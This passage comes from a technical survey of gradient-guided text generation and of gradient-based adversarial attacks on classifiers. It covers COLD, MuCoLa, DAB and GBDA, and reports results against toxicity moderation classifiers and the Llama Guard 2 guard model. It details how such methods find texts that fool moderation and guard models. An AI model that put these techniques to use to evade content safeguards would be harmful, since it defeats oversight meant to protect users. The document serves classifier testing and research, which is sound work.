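φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (ē − e(s))

where e(s) stands for the embeddings of the sample and ē for the averaged ones. One classifier score and one gradient thus stand in for all the completions that resemble s. In the paper's experiments on toxicity, sentiment and topic, more than 95% of the texts had the desired label, with no loss in perplexity. The estimate is a straight-line approximation, though, so it says little about completions unlike the sample, and the program still can't revise a word it has written.

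### Scoring complete texts

An energy function gives every complete text a single number, and lower numbers are better. A simple one adds a language-model term to a classifier term:

E(y) = −ln p(y) + λ · s(y)

Here p(y) is the language model's probability for the whole text y, s(y) is the classifier's "sport" logit and λ is a weight. The energy function also defines a probability for each text,

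π(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(−E) over all possible texts. A text whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely.

The following table gives invented values for four headlines.

| Headline | −ln p | "Sport" logit | Energy, λ = 1 | Energy, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United won the cup final | 12 | 4 | 16 | 52 |
| United settled it in stoppage time | 15 | −1 | 14 | 5 |
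| United won the takeover vote | 14 | −2 | 12 | −6 |
| Vote takeover United bond the | 40 | −5 | 35 | −10 |

If these were the only possible texts, a weight of 1 would give the takeover headline 87% of the probability, the stoppage-time headline 12% and the cup final 2%. A weight of 10 would give the string of jumbled words 98%. Replacing the logit with −ln p(not sport) prevents this at a weight of 1, for the same reason as in word-by-word steering. The target is then the distribution that Bayes' rule gives over whole texts.

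Z can't be computed for a real vocabulary because there are far too many possible texts to sum over. Samplers don't need Z because they use only differences in energy or the gradient of the energy, neither of which depends on it.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics draws samples by repeating a gradient step with some random noise added:

x ← x − η∇E(x) + ε

where η is the step size and ε is the noise. Without noise, the program would slide to the nearest low point and return the same text every time. With the right amount of noise, it wanders and spends most of its time where the energy is low.

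For example, let x be a single number with energy x²/2, so the target is a bell curve with variance 1. With a step size of 0.1, the standard recipe adds noise with variance 0.2. From x = 2, the gradient step moves x to 1.8, and the noise then moves it up or down by about 0.45. After many steps, the values follow a bell curve with variance 1.05. The excess comes from the finite step size and disappears as the steps shrink.

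Langevin dynamics updates continuous variables, but text is discrete. Using it to generate text therefore requires choosing which continuous representation to update and when to convert it back into words.

### COLD: moving the token weights

*COLD Decoding* (Qin, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to use Langevin dynamics for text in this way. COLD works on a soft sequence, which has a fixed number of positions and, at each position, one adjustable logit for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits at each position into the weights of a soft token. COLD fills the sequence with the language model's predictions, then makes 2,000 Langevin updates with a step size of 0.1. It lowers the noise level from 1 to 0.01 during these updates, so that it explores early and settles later.

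At each position, the fluency term compares the soft token's probability weights with the language model's predictions given the preceding soft tokens. The energy is lower when the two agree. A right-to-left language model can provide a second fluency term, so that later words influence earlier ones. Any other term that has a gradient can be added to the sum.

COLD produces the final text from left to right. At each position, it takes the language model's k most likely tokens and picks the one with the highest logit in the soft sequence. Without the restriction to k tokens, competing terms can make the text ungrammatical. Qin and colleagues used a k of 2 or 5, depending on the task, and in two of their three tasks also allowed words that the task required.

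This filter accounts for much of COLD's fluency. When Qin and colleagues varied k in a story-completion task, crowdworkers' grammar ratings fell steadily as the filter loosened:

| k | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (out of 5) | 4.38 | 4.27 | 4.09 | 3.95 | 3.80 |

The filter also limits what the optimisation can achieve. With k at 2 and no extra words, there are only 1,024 possible ten-token texts, and the soft sequence only determines which of them is produced. This makes the rounding problem worse, because the word nearest to a soft token may not be available.

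COLD's output is made more fluent by further steps after the optimisation. In the story tasks, Qin and colleagues generated 16 or 32 samples for each prompt and chose among them by perplexity. They also used the ordinary language model to finish any sentence that was incomplete at the fixed length of 10 or 20 tokens.

Even so, the extra terms reduce fluency somewhat. In a task that required certain keywords, COLD included 94.5% of them, compared with 91.0% for a specialised beam search, but crowdworkers rated its fluency lower, at 2.07 out of 3 compared with 2.53. None of the three tasks used a classifier, so these results don't measure how well COLD works with one.

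### MuCoLa: moving the embeddings

MuCoLa, the method in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, stores an embedding at each position instead of a weight for every token in the vocabulary. For GPT-2 Large, that is 1,280 numbers per position instead of about 50,000. In the paper's memory tests, none of the graphics cards could fit the larger representation for sequences longer than 20 tokens, while MuCoLa's representation fit for sequences of up to 500.

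After each Langevin update, MuCoLa replaces every vector with the nearest token embedding, so each step produces actual text. In preliminary experiments without this projection, most low-energy results were garbled.

MuCoLa also removes the fixed weight λ. The user sets a threshold, such as a toxicity probability below 0.01, and the program adjusts the weight as it goes:

E(y) = −ln p(y) + λ · (f(y) − threshold)

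λ ← max(0, λ + α · (f(y) − threshold))

where f(y) is the classifier's score and α is a step size. With a threshold of 0.5 and an α of 1, a draft that scores 0.73 raises the weight by 0.23, and a later draft that scores 0.30 lowers it by 0.20. Once the text has stayed below the threshold for long enough, the weight reaches zero and only the language-model term remains. The actual program applies the rule to the logarithm of the score.

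The method needs gradients from both models, and both must use the same embedding table. Its classifiers were therefore rebuilt around GPT-2's embeddings, as described earlier. The method also needs a fixed length and takes 15 to 20 times as long as ordinary generation.

In the main experiment, GPT-2 Large continued 10,000 harmless prompts 25 times each. Without steering, 52% of the prompts produced at least one continuation that Perspective API classified as toxic. MuCoLa reduced this to 8.8%. Perplexity rose only from 25.5 to 29.9, and results on an automatic grammar check barely changed. A stricter threshold reduced toxicity further with little effect on perplexity. Texts of 50 tokens often ended in repetition, to which language models tend to assign high probability.

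Some of this fluency arises because MuCoLa returns ordinary output from the language model when the search fails repeatedly, whether or not that output satisfies the constraint. A tester would have to count those outputs as failures.

### Do these programs sample what they claim to?

Both methods are meant to draw texts with the probabilities π that the energy function defines. *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024) showed that neither does so, even if it runs forever.

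Their example for COLD uses the words "water" and "beer", which have equal energy and so should be equally common in the output. A sampler that moves through continuous space is about equally likely to land near either word. But "beer" has slang synonyms close by, and rounding turns many of the points near "beer" into one of those. If the nearby points were split equally between "beer" and three synonyms, COLD would return "beer" only a quarter as often as "water".

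MuCoLa has a different flaw, which is that its updates use the gradient of the energy at each word but never the energy itself. Two energy functions can have the same gradient at every word but assign the words different energies. For example, "match" and "market" could have equal energy under one function, while under the other "market" is higher by 2 and should therefore be about seven times rarer than "match". MuCoLa would behave identically in both cases, so it can produce the right word frequencies for at most one of them.

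Du and colleagues confirmed this on a toy language model with two words and five positions, small enough to compute every probability exactly. The COLD-like sampler settled far from the target. MuCoLa came close for some step sizes but didn't match it for any. *Structured Voronoi Sampling*, an earlier method by three of the same researchers, was exact, but only because the toy model is symmetric. With real embeddings, it would need correction factors that nobody can compute.

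#### The correction

There is a standard repair for samplers with the wrong long-run probabilities, called the Metropolis–Hastings test. The program treats each update as a proposal. It accepts a move from text x to text x′ with probability

min(1, [π(x′) · q(x | x′)] / [π(x) · q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ from x. The unknown Z cancels out. For example, if two texts have energies of 1 and 2 and the program proposes each from the other equally often, it always accepts the move to the lower energy and accepts the reverse move 37% of the time. In the long run it spends 73% of its time on the better text, exactly as π requires.

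COLD and MuCoLa can't use this test in practice. Finding MuCoLa's q, for example, requires computing the probability that a noisy step lands in the region that rounds to a given word, which is an integral over about a thousand dimensions. The available algorithms barely got past 100 dimensions when Du and colleagues tried them.

Their solution is to skip the continuous step and propose real words directly:

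q(x′ | x) ∝ exp( −½ ∇E(x) · (x′ − x) − ‖x′ − x‖ₚᵖ / 2α )

The gradient term favours words that should lower the energy. The distance term discourages words far from the current one, where the gradient is unreliable. Each position needs only an ordinary softmax over the vocabulary, so q is easy to compute, which makes the test possible. This sampler is called p-NCG. A second sampler, GwL, changes one position at a time and never proposes the word that is already there. The best results came from starting with p-NCG and switching to GwL once a sentence had taken shape.

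#### The effect on fluency

Du and colleagues tested the samplers on restaurant reviews about a given type of food and on texts with a given sentiment. They measured success with a separately trained classifier.

| Method | Topic: success | Topic: perplexity | Sentiment: success | Sentiment: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered GPT-2 | 12% | 5.1 | 55% | 21.3 |
| FUDGE | 30% | 5.6 | 57% | 24.3 |
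| MuCoLa | 58% | 33.1 | 66% | 85.7 |
| *Structured Voronoi Sampling* | 92% | 13.9 | 84% | 32.7 |
| p-NCG | 96% | 6.8 | 92% | 39.0 |
| p-NCG, then GwL | 99% | 5.2 | 96% | 23.6 |

The combined sampler was the most successful and had nearly the same perplexity as unsteered text. Its guarantee of a correct long-run distribution can't fully explain this, because P-NCG alone has the same guarantee, yet its perplexity on sentiment was higher than that of the uncorrected Voronoi method. The guarantee applies to a sampler that runs indefinitely, but real samplers stop after a limited number of steps, so how fast they approach the target distribution also matters.

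MuCoLa's scores here are also much worse than in its own paper, where its texts had about the same perplexity as unsteered ones. Du and colleagues ran it with a fixed weight on the classifier instead of the adjustable thresholds, which may explain some of the difference. They measured fluency only by perplexity.

#### Why a biased sampler may still be useful

Du and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful sampler does not necessarily produce better text than a biased one. The biased sampler may reach good texts sooner, and its bias might even compensate for a flaw in the energy function.

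A tester who only wants to find a moderation classifier's errors doesn't need the guarantee, because they check each text individually, and a misclassified match report is an error however the program found it. A biased sampler just finds some errors more easily than others. The guarantee matters if the tester wants to draw conclusions from frequencies, for example that most of the classifier's errors involve words about money. With COLD, such a pattern could reflect which words have few close neighbours. Even a perfect sampler produces texts with the frequencies that the energy function defines, which may be very different from those in real posts.

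### Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing

Pynadath and Zhang (2025), in *Controlled LLM Decoding via Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing*, also blame continuous space, but for a practical reason. They argue that small continuous updates change too few words, so the program explores too few texts to find one that is both fluent and satisfies the constraint. Their method, DAB, keeps two sequences of real tokens. The response Y is the text itself, and the bias sequence B is a guide that doesn't have to be readable. Given a prompt X, their joint distribution is

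P(Y, B | X) ∝ p(Y | X, B) · exp(f(B | X))

where f is higher when the constraint is better satisfied. The language model is responsible for Y and the classifier for B. DAB alternates between them:

1. The language model writes a draft in the usual way.
2. The program copies the draft into B and computes the classifier's gradient for every possible token at every position. It then samples a new bias token for each position, favouring those that should improve the classifier's score.
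3. The language model writes the text again from left to right. At each position, the program penalises tokens according to the distance between their embeddings and the bias token's, and picks the best one.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, the program returns the draft that best satisfies the constraint.

A bias token can influence the text without appearing in it, as the three-word vocabulary from the previous section shows. Suppose the language model's logits are 3.0 for "match", 0.6 for "market" and 2.7 for "meeting", and the bias token is "market". The squared distances from "market" are 8, 0 and 2. DAB scales these to the same overall size as the logits, which gives penalties of 3.96, 0 and 0.99 at a weight of 1. The adjusted logits are −0.96, 0.60 and 1.71, so the program writes "meeting", which is closer to "market" than "match" is and fits the sentence much more naturally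 than "market" does.

DAB needs the classifier's gradient but not the language model's, because the language model rewrites the text in every round. DAB generated 23.2 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, a 2023 method that also rewrites text from left to right but steers it with continuous bias vectors.

Pynadath and Zhang compared the methods on positive sentiment. In the table, the guiding classifier supplied the gradient. The two independent classifiers were trained on Yelp business reviews and SST-2 film reviews. The grammar score is an automatic estimate of the probability that the text is grammatical.

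| Method | Guiding classifier | Yelp classifier | SST-2 classifier | Grammar | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuCoLa | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 | 0.681 | 34.8 |
| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 | 0.731 | 15.9 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 | 0.874 | 9.9 |
| DAB | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 | 0.860 | 11.8 |

DAB satisfied all three classifiers best, and its fluency was close to BOLT's. On the task of avoiding toxic text, the highest toxicity score for each prompt averaged 0.211 with DAB and between 0.264 and 0.269 with the other three methods. DAB also had the lowest perplexity on that task.

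These results only partly support the argument against continuous space. BOLT also works in continuous space, yet its text was slightly more fluent than DAB's on sentiment and far more fluent than COLD's or MuCoLa's. In both BOLT and DAB, the language model writes the text from left to right, which probably explains most of the gain in fluency. Working with real tokens seems to have improved control and speed. It also made the process more stable, since BOLT's perplexity worsened over successive rounds and DAB's did not.

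Du and colleagues' objection also applies to DAB. It takes a single approximate step to choose B and picks the highest-scoring token for Y instead of sampling, so it doesn't draw exactly from its own joint distribution. The classifier term applies to B, so a good classifier score for B doesn't guarantee one for the text.

### Successors in 2026

The same research group has since applied the idea to larger models. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, use the gradient of a reward model, which scores the quality of a chatbot's answers. They argue that updating every position equally makes long texts unstable. Their method, GGRO, intervenes only where the next token is uncertain, as measured by the entropy of the language model's predictions. There it inserts one token chosen with the reward model's gradient, and the language model continues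 from that token. GGRO generates several versions of each passage and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Lin and Zhang also tested SEA, a 2025 method that makes COLD-style Langevin updates to the logits. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SEA lowered the average helpfulness rating given by another language model from 8.03 to 7.34. GGRO raised it to 8.75, but generating 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward achieved 8.67 without using gradients.

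The gradients of large reward models turned out to be noisy. On ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, GGRO reached 95% accuracy when it inserted the token ranked highest by the gradient. When it instead sampled the token with probabilities weighted by the gradient, as DAB does, accuracy fell to 89%, below the 93% it reached without any gradient. If large guard models have similarly noisy gradients, a sampler that worked well with a small encoder may not work with them.

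Another approach is to use a diffusion language model, which produces text by repeatedly refining a noisy version of it and so doesn't have to write from left to right. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) steers these models towards a high score for the whole text. According to the paper, gradient guidance for text typically needs a continuous approximation, which may introduce errors, while methods without gradients apply more widely but often need a lot of computation.

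### When the classifier is the model under test

Researchers built all these methods to control text for benign purposes, such as making it more positive, keeping it on topic or avoiding toxicity. They use the classifier as a stand-in for human judgement and hope it is right. A tester can use the same mathematics to look for cases where the classifier is wrong.

This reverses the meaning of some results. Lin and Zhang found that when a program picks the highest-scoring answer from more and more candidates, the reward keeps rising while accuracy eventually falls. This didn't happen with their method, GGRO, which they count as an advantage. But someone testing the reward model would be most interested in the wrong answers that score highly. Similarly, BOLT's texts scored 0.903 with the guiding classifier but only 0.747 with the Yelp classifier. Some of that gap may come from errors in the guiding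 classifier, but it could also arise because the Yelp classifier learned from a different kind of review, and a person would have to read the texts to find out.

As in word-by-word steering, the tester also has to supply a preference for texts that are still about sport. In the headline example, the only adversarial input was "United settled it in stoppage time", which had 12% of the probability at a weight of 1. Adding 10 to the energy of every headline that a reader wouldn't call sport would raise that to 88%. But a reader can't label the text at every step of the program, so the tester has to approximate this term. One option is COLD's reward for sharing words with a reference text, though shared words don't guarantee the same label. Another is a second classifier, but the program may exploit that classifier's errors instead.

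The two demands may also be hard to meet together. When MuCoLa had to generate texts with a positive sentiment that contained a typically negative word, or the reverse, it failed about 90% of the time. A tester who wants an obvious match report with a low "sport" score is asking for something similar. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has no such errors.

MuCoLa's thresholds suit testing well. A moderation system publishes any text that scores below its threshold, so there is no reason to lower the score further at the expense of fluency.

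### What each method assumes

Of the methods in the table below, COLD, MuCoLa and the samplers of Du and colleagues get their fluency by including the language model's probability in the energy, so they need the language model's gradient. The others get it by generating text from left to right with the language model, and need a gradient only from the classifier or reward model.

| Method | Gradient needed | Where fluency enters | What it presupposes |
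|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | Language model and classifier, for the token weights | Energy term, top-k filter, choice of samples by perplexity | Shared vocabulary; a good text among the top-k tokens; fixed length |
| MuCoLa | Language model and classifier, for the embeddings | Energy term, projection onto real tokens, ordinary output as a fallback | Shared embedding table; fixed length |
| p-NCG and GwL | Language model and classifier, for the embeddings | Energy term, enforced by the acceptance test | Both models take the same embeddings; fixed length |
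| SConE | Classifier only | Language model's probabilities for the top-k next tokens | An auxiliary model to write sample completions; classifier embeddings for the language model's tokens; a maximum length |
| DAB | Classifier only | Repeated left-to-right writing by the language model | Shared vocabulary; access to the language model's logits and embeddings; fixed length |
| GGRO | Reward model only | Ordinary writing between the inserted tokens | Shared vocabulary; access to the language model's probabilities; uncertain positions where one token can change the course of the text |

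## Experiments with full access to the classifier

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack), introduced by Guo and colleagues in 2021, uses gradients to rewrite an existing text so that a classifier mislabels it. It draws soft tokens with Gumbel-softmax, scores them with a language model, and penalizes departures from the original text. Since the original's label is known, the penalty serves as a proxy for preserving that label. GBDA became the standard comparison for later attacks of this kind.

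### How GBDA works

Like COLD, GBDA adjusts a logit for every vocabulary token at each position, so a text of 200 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 has six million logits. At each position, the original token's logit starts at 12 or 15 and the others start at 0. With this vocabulary, that gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, so the search begins close to the original text.

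At each of 100 steps, GBDA draws ten soft versions z of the original text x and adjusts the numbers to lower the average of

margin(z) + λ₁ · NLL(z) + λ₂ · (1 − R(x, z))

The first term measures how far the classifier is from a confident mistake:

margin(z) = max(0, φ_true − φ_other + κ)

φ_true is the logit of the correct label, and φ_other is the highest logit of any other label. Suppose a news classifier gives a story logits of 4.0 for "world", the correct label, and 1.5 for "business", and κ is 3. The classifier term is then 5.5, and it reaches 0 once "business" is ahead by 3. After that it has no gradient, so further steps improve only the other two terms. Requiring this lead also leaves some room for it to shrink during rounding.

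NLL is the negative log-probability of the text under a language model, extended to soft tokens much as in COLD. R is BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. It matches each token of the original to the most similar token in the new text, using vectors that depend on context, and averages these similarities with more weight on rare words. Guo and colleagues set λ₁ to 1 and tuned λ₂ between 20 and 200.

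When the optimisation ends, GBDA draws real tokens from the final probabilities and runs the classifier on the resulting text. It repeats this up to 100 times and stops at the first text the classifier gets wrong.

### GBDA's results

Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts per task. The table gives the results for BERT. A separate sentence encoder measured similarity on a scale where 1 means identical.

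| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 95.1% | 3.5% | 0.80 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 99.2% | 7.1% | 0.80 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 97.3% | 4.4% | 0.94 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.0% | 1.8% | 0.96 |

Results were similar for classifiers built on GPT-2 and XLM, a multilingual model. On AG News, an earlier attack that used only the classifier's scores cut BERT's accuracy to 10.6%, so the gradient-based attack lowered it by about seven percentage points more.

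The accuracies after the attack are low partly because the attack succeeds if any of 100 draws fools the classifier. If each draw had only a 4% chance of doing so, 100 draws would succeed 98% of the time. An accuracy of 3.5% therefore doesn't mean that most of the texts GBDA generates are misclassified. Guo and colleagues tokenized each finished text again before counting it, so the figures account for the tokenizer mismatch described earlier.

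The strength of the similarity penalty also matters. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) ran GBDA on its own BERT classifiers and found that a small penalty gave very poor text on AG News. With λ₂ at 200, the success rate was 70%, while the accuracies in the table imply about 96%. Some of this gap may come from differences between the two classifiers.

The two papers also differ on GBDA's speed. Guo and colleagues report about 20 seconds per example and call this comparable to the score-based method BERT-Attack. On short film-review sentences, Hou and colleagues measured 11.4 seconds for GBDA and 1.7 seconds for BERT-Attack.

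Their own method, TextGrad, considers only replacements suggested by a masked language model, which is trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. The gradient determines which positions to change and which suggestions to use. TextGrad then draws 20 versions and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity. On AG News it succeeded 75% of the time with a perplexity of 303, compared with 457 for GBDA. But a method that used only scores had the same success rate and a perplexity of 147, so gradient access did not guarantee more fluent text.

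### GBDA's fluency and its changes of meaning

GBDA chooses the token at each position independently of the others, which limits the fluency of its text. Suppose "interest rates" and "share prices" would both fool the classifier, and GBDA gives each word a probability of one half at its position. Half of the draws would then be "interest prices" or "share rates". The language-model term can reduce such mismatches only by pushing both positions towards the same phrase. GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens, so it can't replace "cut" with "decided to reduce" unless the original has spare positions.

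Guo and colleagues give only examples as evidence for the language-model term. They attacked a news item about Turkey's talks on joining the European Union with and without the term. The attack without it ran some tokens together into non-words such as "accessrage", while the attack with it produced only real words, though the text now described accession talks with Barcelona. This suggests that the term helps, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because it includes no perplexities or human ratings.

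Crowdworkers tested how noticeable GBDA's changes were. They saw two snippets, one of them altered, and had ten seconds to pick the altered one. In more than 3,000 trials they were right 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One would expect this result if they recognised the alteration in about half of the pairs and guessed in the rest. They were right 78% of the time for BAE, a simpler attack that replaces words without using gradients. GBDA's changes were thus about as noticeable as BAE's, although GBDA fooled the classifier more often.

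The workers did not say whether the altered reviews were positive or negative, so the test provides no evidence that the true labels survived, and in some published examples the labels did not survive. The paper gives three examples for MNLI, where the classifier decides whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one, the second statement originally said that there was "no assigned value" for pesticide levels in water, which contradicted the first. GBDA changed "no" to "varying", and the classifier stopped classifying it as a contradiction. Guo and colleagues count this as a success, but the old label was no longer correct. In another example, GBDA turned "isn't" into "isn also", which garbles the negation on which the label depended.

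BERTScore's weighting helps explain these cases, because it can penalize swapping in a near-synonym more than a change that reverses the meaning. If "no" has 2% of the total weight and its closest match in the new text has a similarity of 0.6, replacing it lowers the score by 0.008. If "pesticide" has 20% of the weight, replacing it with a near-synonym that has a similarity of 0.9 lowers the score by 0.02.

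Other methods that replace words have the same problem. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) tested nine of them, though not GBDA. People correctly labelled 72% of the altered texts, compared with 89% of the unaltered ones.

### Searching an autoencoder's latent space

Another approach is to search only among texts that a generator can produce. In *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2020) looked for a short phrase that would mislead a classifier when placed in front of any text. They used an autoencoder, which compresses a sentence into a vector and rebuilds the sentence from it. A second network turns random noise into such vectors, which the autoencoder decodes into phrases.

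Song and colleagues search over the noise vector that an autoencoder turns into a phrase, rather than over the words. At each step, the program places the phrase in front of a batch of texts, computes how the classifier's error depends on the noise, and moves the noise in the direction that increases the error. The noise must stay within a fixed distance of its starting point, because the autoencoder produces unnatural phrases when the noise is far from typical. Song and colleagues ran the search from 256 starting points with 1,000 steps each, and chose the final phrase by a combination of the classifier's accuracy and GPT-2's loss.

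The method was tested on a small recurrent network that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the network's accuracy when different kinds of eight-word phrase were placed before the text.

| Phrase | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 89.0% |
| Best of 256 random phrases from the autoencoder | 39.7% | 43.2% |
| Gradient search through the autoencoder | 8.6% | 27.0% |
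| Gradient search over words, with no fluency constraint | 2.9% | 15.5% |

The fluency constraint made the gradient-based searches somewhat less successful, but they still did far better than random phrases. The comparison favours the gradient-based method, however, because each of its 256 searches took 1,000 steps, while the random method tried only 256 phrases in all. A random search using the same amount of computation might have narrowed the difference.

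Crowdworkers rated 44% of the texts with these phrases as natural, compared with 23% for the unconstrained search and 83% for real text. Some of that fluency comes from including GPT-2's loss in the final ranking of candidates. Without it, the phrases were slightly more effective, but for positive reviews their perplexity rose from about 940 to about 6,600. Across the 256 candidates for negative reviews, naturalness and effectiveness were almost uncorrelated (−0.08), so a tester could select for fluency with little loss of effectiveness.

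Song and colleagues banned words that express sentiment, since "dreadful" in front of a favourable review could change its true label. The ban did not prevent label changes in their second task, which resembles MNLI. Placing "he was jailed" in front of the second statement reduced the classifier's accuracy from 90% to 0.06% on pairs where that statement had followed from the first. But a first statement about a man playing a guitar does not imply that he was jailed, so the old label is no longer correct. Random three-word phrases from the autoencoder reduced accuracy to 0.09%. Song and colleagues conclude that these pairs are easy to attack, but the more likely explanation is that almost any added claim changes the right answer.

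### Perturbing embeddings and decoding them

*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents T-PGD, which deals with the rounding problem by having a trained network choose the words. T-PGD shifts the original text's embeddings in the direction that increases a classifier's error. The shifted embeddings pass through 7 to 11 of BERT's layers, depending on the task, and BERT's original fill-in-the-blank output layer converts the result into words. By then, each position's vector contains information about the rest of the sentence, so the choice of word takes its neighbours into account. GBDA can't do this because it draws each word independently.

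A small shift in the embeddings usually produces the original sentence. T-PGD continues from the shifted embeddings instead of returning to the original ones, so small steps add up until a word changes. Suppose the output changes from "profit" to "earnings" once an embedding has moved by 0.35, and each step moves it by 0.1. The first three steps leave the text unchanged, and the fourth replaces the word. A method that rounded to the nearest word after every step would return to "profit" each time and never reach "earnings".

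Larger shifts can turn the sentence into nonsense, so a second term in the objective rewards embeddings from which BERT can still reconstruct the original. Removing this term raised the success rate on one task from 97% to 100%, but it also raised perplexity from 344 to 876. T-PGD also rejects candidates that contain an antonym of an original word or fall below a similarity threshold.

Yuan and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified texts for each of four models on three tasks and succeeded on 94% to 99% of them. They had full access to a surrogate, their own BERT classifier, and took the gradient from it. They used only the target's predicted labels, even when the target was also based on BERT.

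They also replaced the gradient shifts with random noise of about the same size. Success against BERT on film reviews fell from 97% to 47%. So the gradient roughly doubled the success rate, but shifting the embeddings at random and letting BERT choose the words still fooled the classifier on almost half of the texts.

Three people then judged 100 original sentences and 100 altered ones without knowing which were which. They gave the expected label to 92% of the originals and 68% of the altered sentences, and the average fluency rating fell from 4.63 to 3.52 out of 5. The attack's success rate was 97%, so about two-thirds of the attacks produced a text that fooled the classifier and kept its label according to the judges. Perplexity rose less with GBDA than with T-PGD in 10 of the 12 comparisons, although according to the paper, T-PGD's texts had the lowest perplexity on two of the three tasks.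 GBDA succeeded less often in those tests and stayed less close to the original meaning.

### Toxicity classifiers and a guard model

GBDA, Song and colleagues' method and T-PGD were tested on news topics, reviews and pairs of statements. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025, revised 2026) attacked moderation classifiers in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a similar encoder, on each of two datasets. Jigsaw contains comments written by people, and ToxiGen contains statements about minority groups generated by GPT-3. They attacked each of the four resulting classifiers with 7,400 texts.

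The attack comes from Waghela, Sen and Rakshit (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Text Attacks on BERT Models with Projected Gradient Descent*. Each step updates the embeddings by the rule

x ← clip(x + α · sign(∇J))

where J is the classifier's error. The sign function ignores the size of each entry in the gradient, so every number in an embedding moves up or down by the same amount α. With an α of 0.1 and a gradient of (0.4, −0.02), an embedding at (0.5, 1.5) moves to (0.6, 1.4). The clip function limits the total change. The program then replaces the shifted embeddings with nearby real tokens, guided by a masked language model.

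This method substitutes words in an existing text rather than generating text from left to right. Any fluency comes from the words it leaves unchanged and from the masked model's suggestions. Waghela and colleagues reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 7.4% while changing 9.3% of the words, but left human evaluation to future work. They also say that an image-recognition network such as ResNet helps keep the changes imperceptible, but don't explain how this would work for text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga likewise report no measure of fluency and no human check of the labels.

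The success rates and the reported accuracies after the attack in the table below come from their paper. The last column is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the success rate from the accuracy before the attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Success rate | Reported accuracy after | Estimated accuracy on all attacked texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 94.9% | 67.9% | 0.06% | at least 27% |
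| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 94.5% | 32.6% | 0.21% | at least 62% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.3% | 69.1% | 0.20% | at least 13% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.2% | 60.8% | 0.09% | at least 25% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured these near-zero accuracies only on texts for which the attack had already succeeded. For BERT on Jigsaw, the set contains 5,026 texts, exactly the number of successes. Accuracy on such texts is bound to be close to zero, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the classifiers are "entirely vulnerable" to this kind of attack. The RoBERTa classifier for Jigsaw withstood the attack on about two-thirds of all the texts attacked. The selection does make sense for the rest of their study, which uses these texts to compare ways of repairing the classifiers.

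The Jigsaw successes are also mostly wrongful blocks. Only 583 of the 7,400 comments were toxic, so at least 4,443 of BERT's 5,026 errors and 1,832 of RoBERTa's 2,415 were harmless comments labelled toxic after the change. These errors matter to an operator, but the 67.9% success rate against BERT doesn't mean that two-thirds of toxic comments could get past the classifier.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta that predates Llama Guard 4. They took the gradient from the model's scores for the first output token, "safe" or "unsafe", and changed only the user's text, not the instructions around it. The attack succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 ToxiGen statements (80.45%).

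That rate is higher than the model's accuracy before the attack, which was 69.2% on a sample of 500 statements. At that accuracy, it would have classified about 1,384 of the 2,000 statements correctly without an attack, so at least 225 of the successes were probably statements it already got wrong. Even without them, the result shows that gradient-guided substitution can work on a guard model of this size. This had been in doubt because the gradients of large reward models are noisy. A control with random substitutions, like the one for T-PGD, would show how much of the success depends on the gradient. The texts that fooled BERT and RoBERTa rarely fooled Llama Guard 2, so its errors seem to be largely different from theirs.

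### Success rates and error rates

Experiments with full access are a good way to show that a classifier makes errors, even rare ones. The success rate is the share of starting texts for which a search found an error, so it is a very poor measure of how often the classifier makes errors on the posts it receives.

For example, suppose each word in a 20-word match report on the business board has ten acceptable substitutes. There are then 1.14 million ways to replace exactly three words. If the classifier misses one version in 100,000, about 11 of them would get through. A program that follows the gradient might find one of these for every match report it starts from, a success rate of 100%. But if users chose among the same versions at random, only 0.001% of their posts would get through. Real users don't choose at random, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

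Success rates also depend on the limits researchers set. When Hou and colleagues allowed TextGrad to change 5% of the words in a film review, it fooled BERT 32% of the time. At 25% of the words, it succeeded 94% of the time. RoBERTa's low rate on Jigsaw may understate its vulnerability, as Furniturewala and Zubiaga acknowledge, because the attack took its substitute words from BERT. Two classifiers are therefore comparable only under the same limits and with an attack that suits both. To estimate how often users encounter errors, the board's operator would need to have people label a random sample of real posts.

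## Experiments without gradient access

An auditor without a classifier's weights can't compute its gradient directly. They can instead use a surrogate model's gradient, estimate the gradient from the classifier's scores, or have a language model propose rewrites, which needs no gradient. Comparing the results with those on open-weight classifiers gives some idea of how much the gradient contributes.

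### Transfer between similar classifiers

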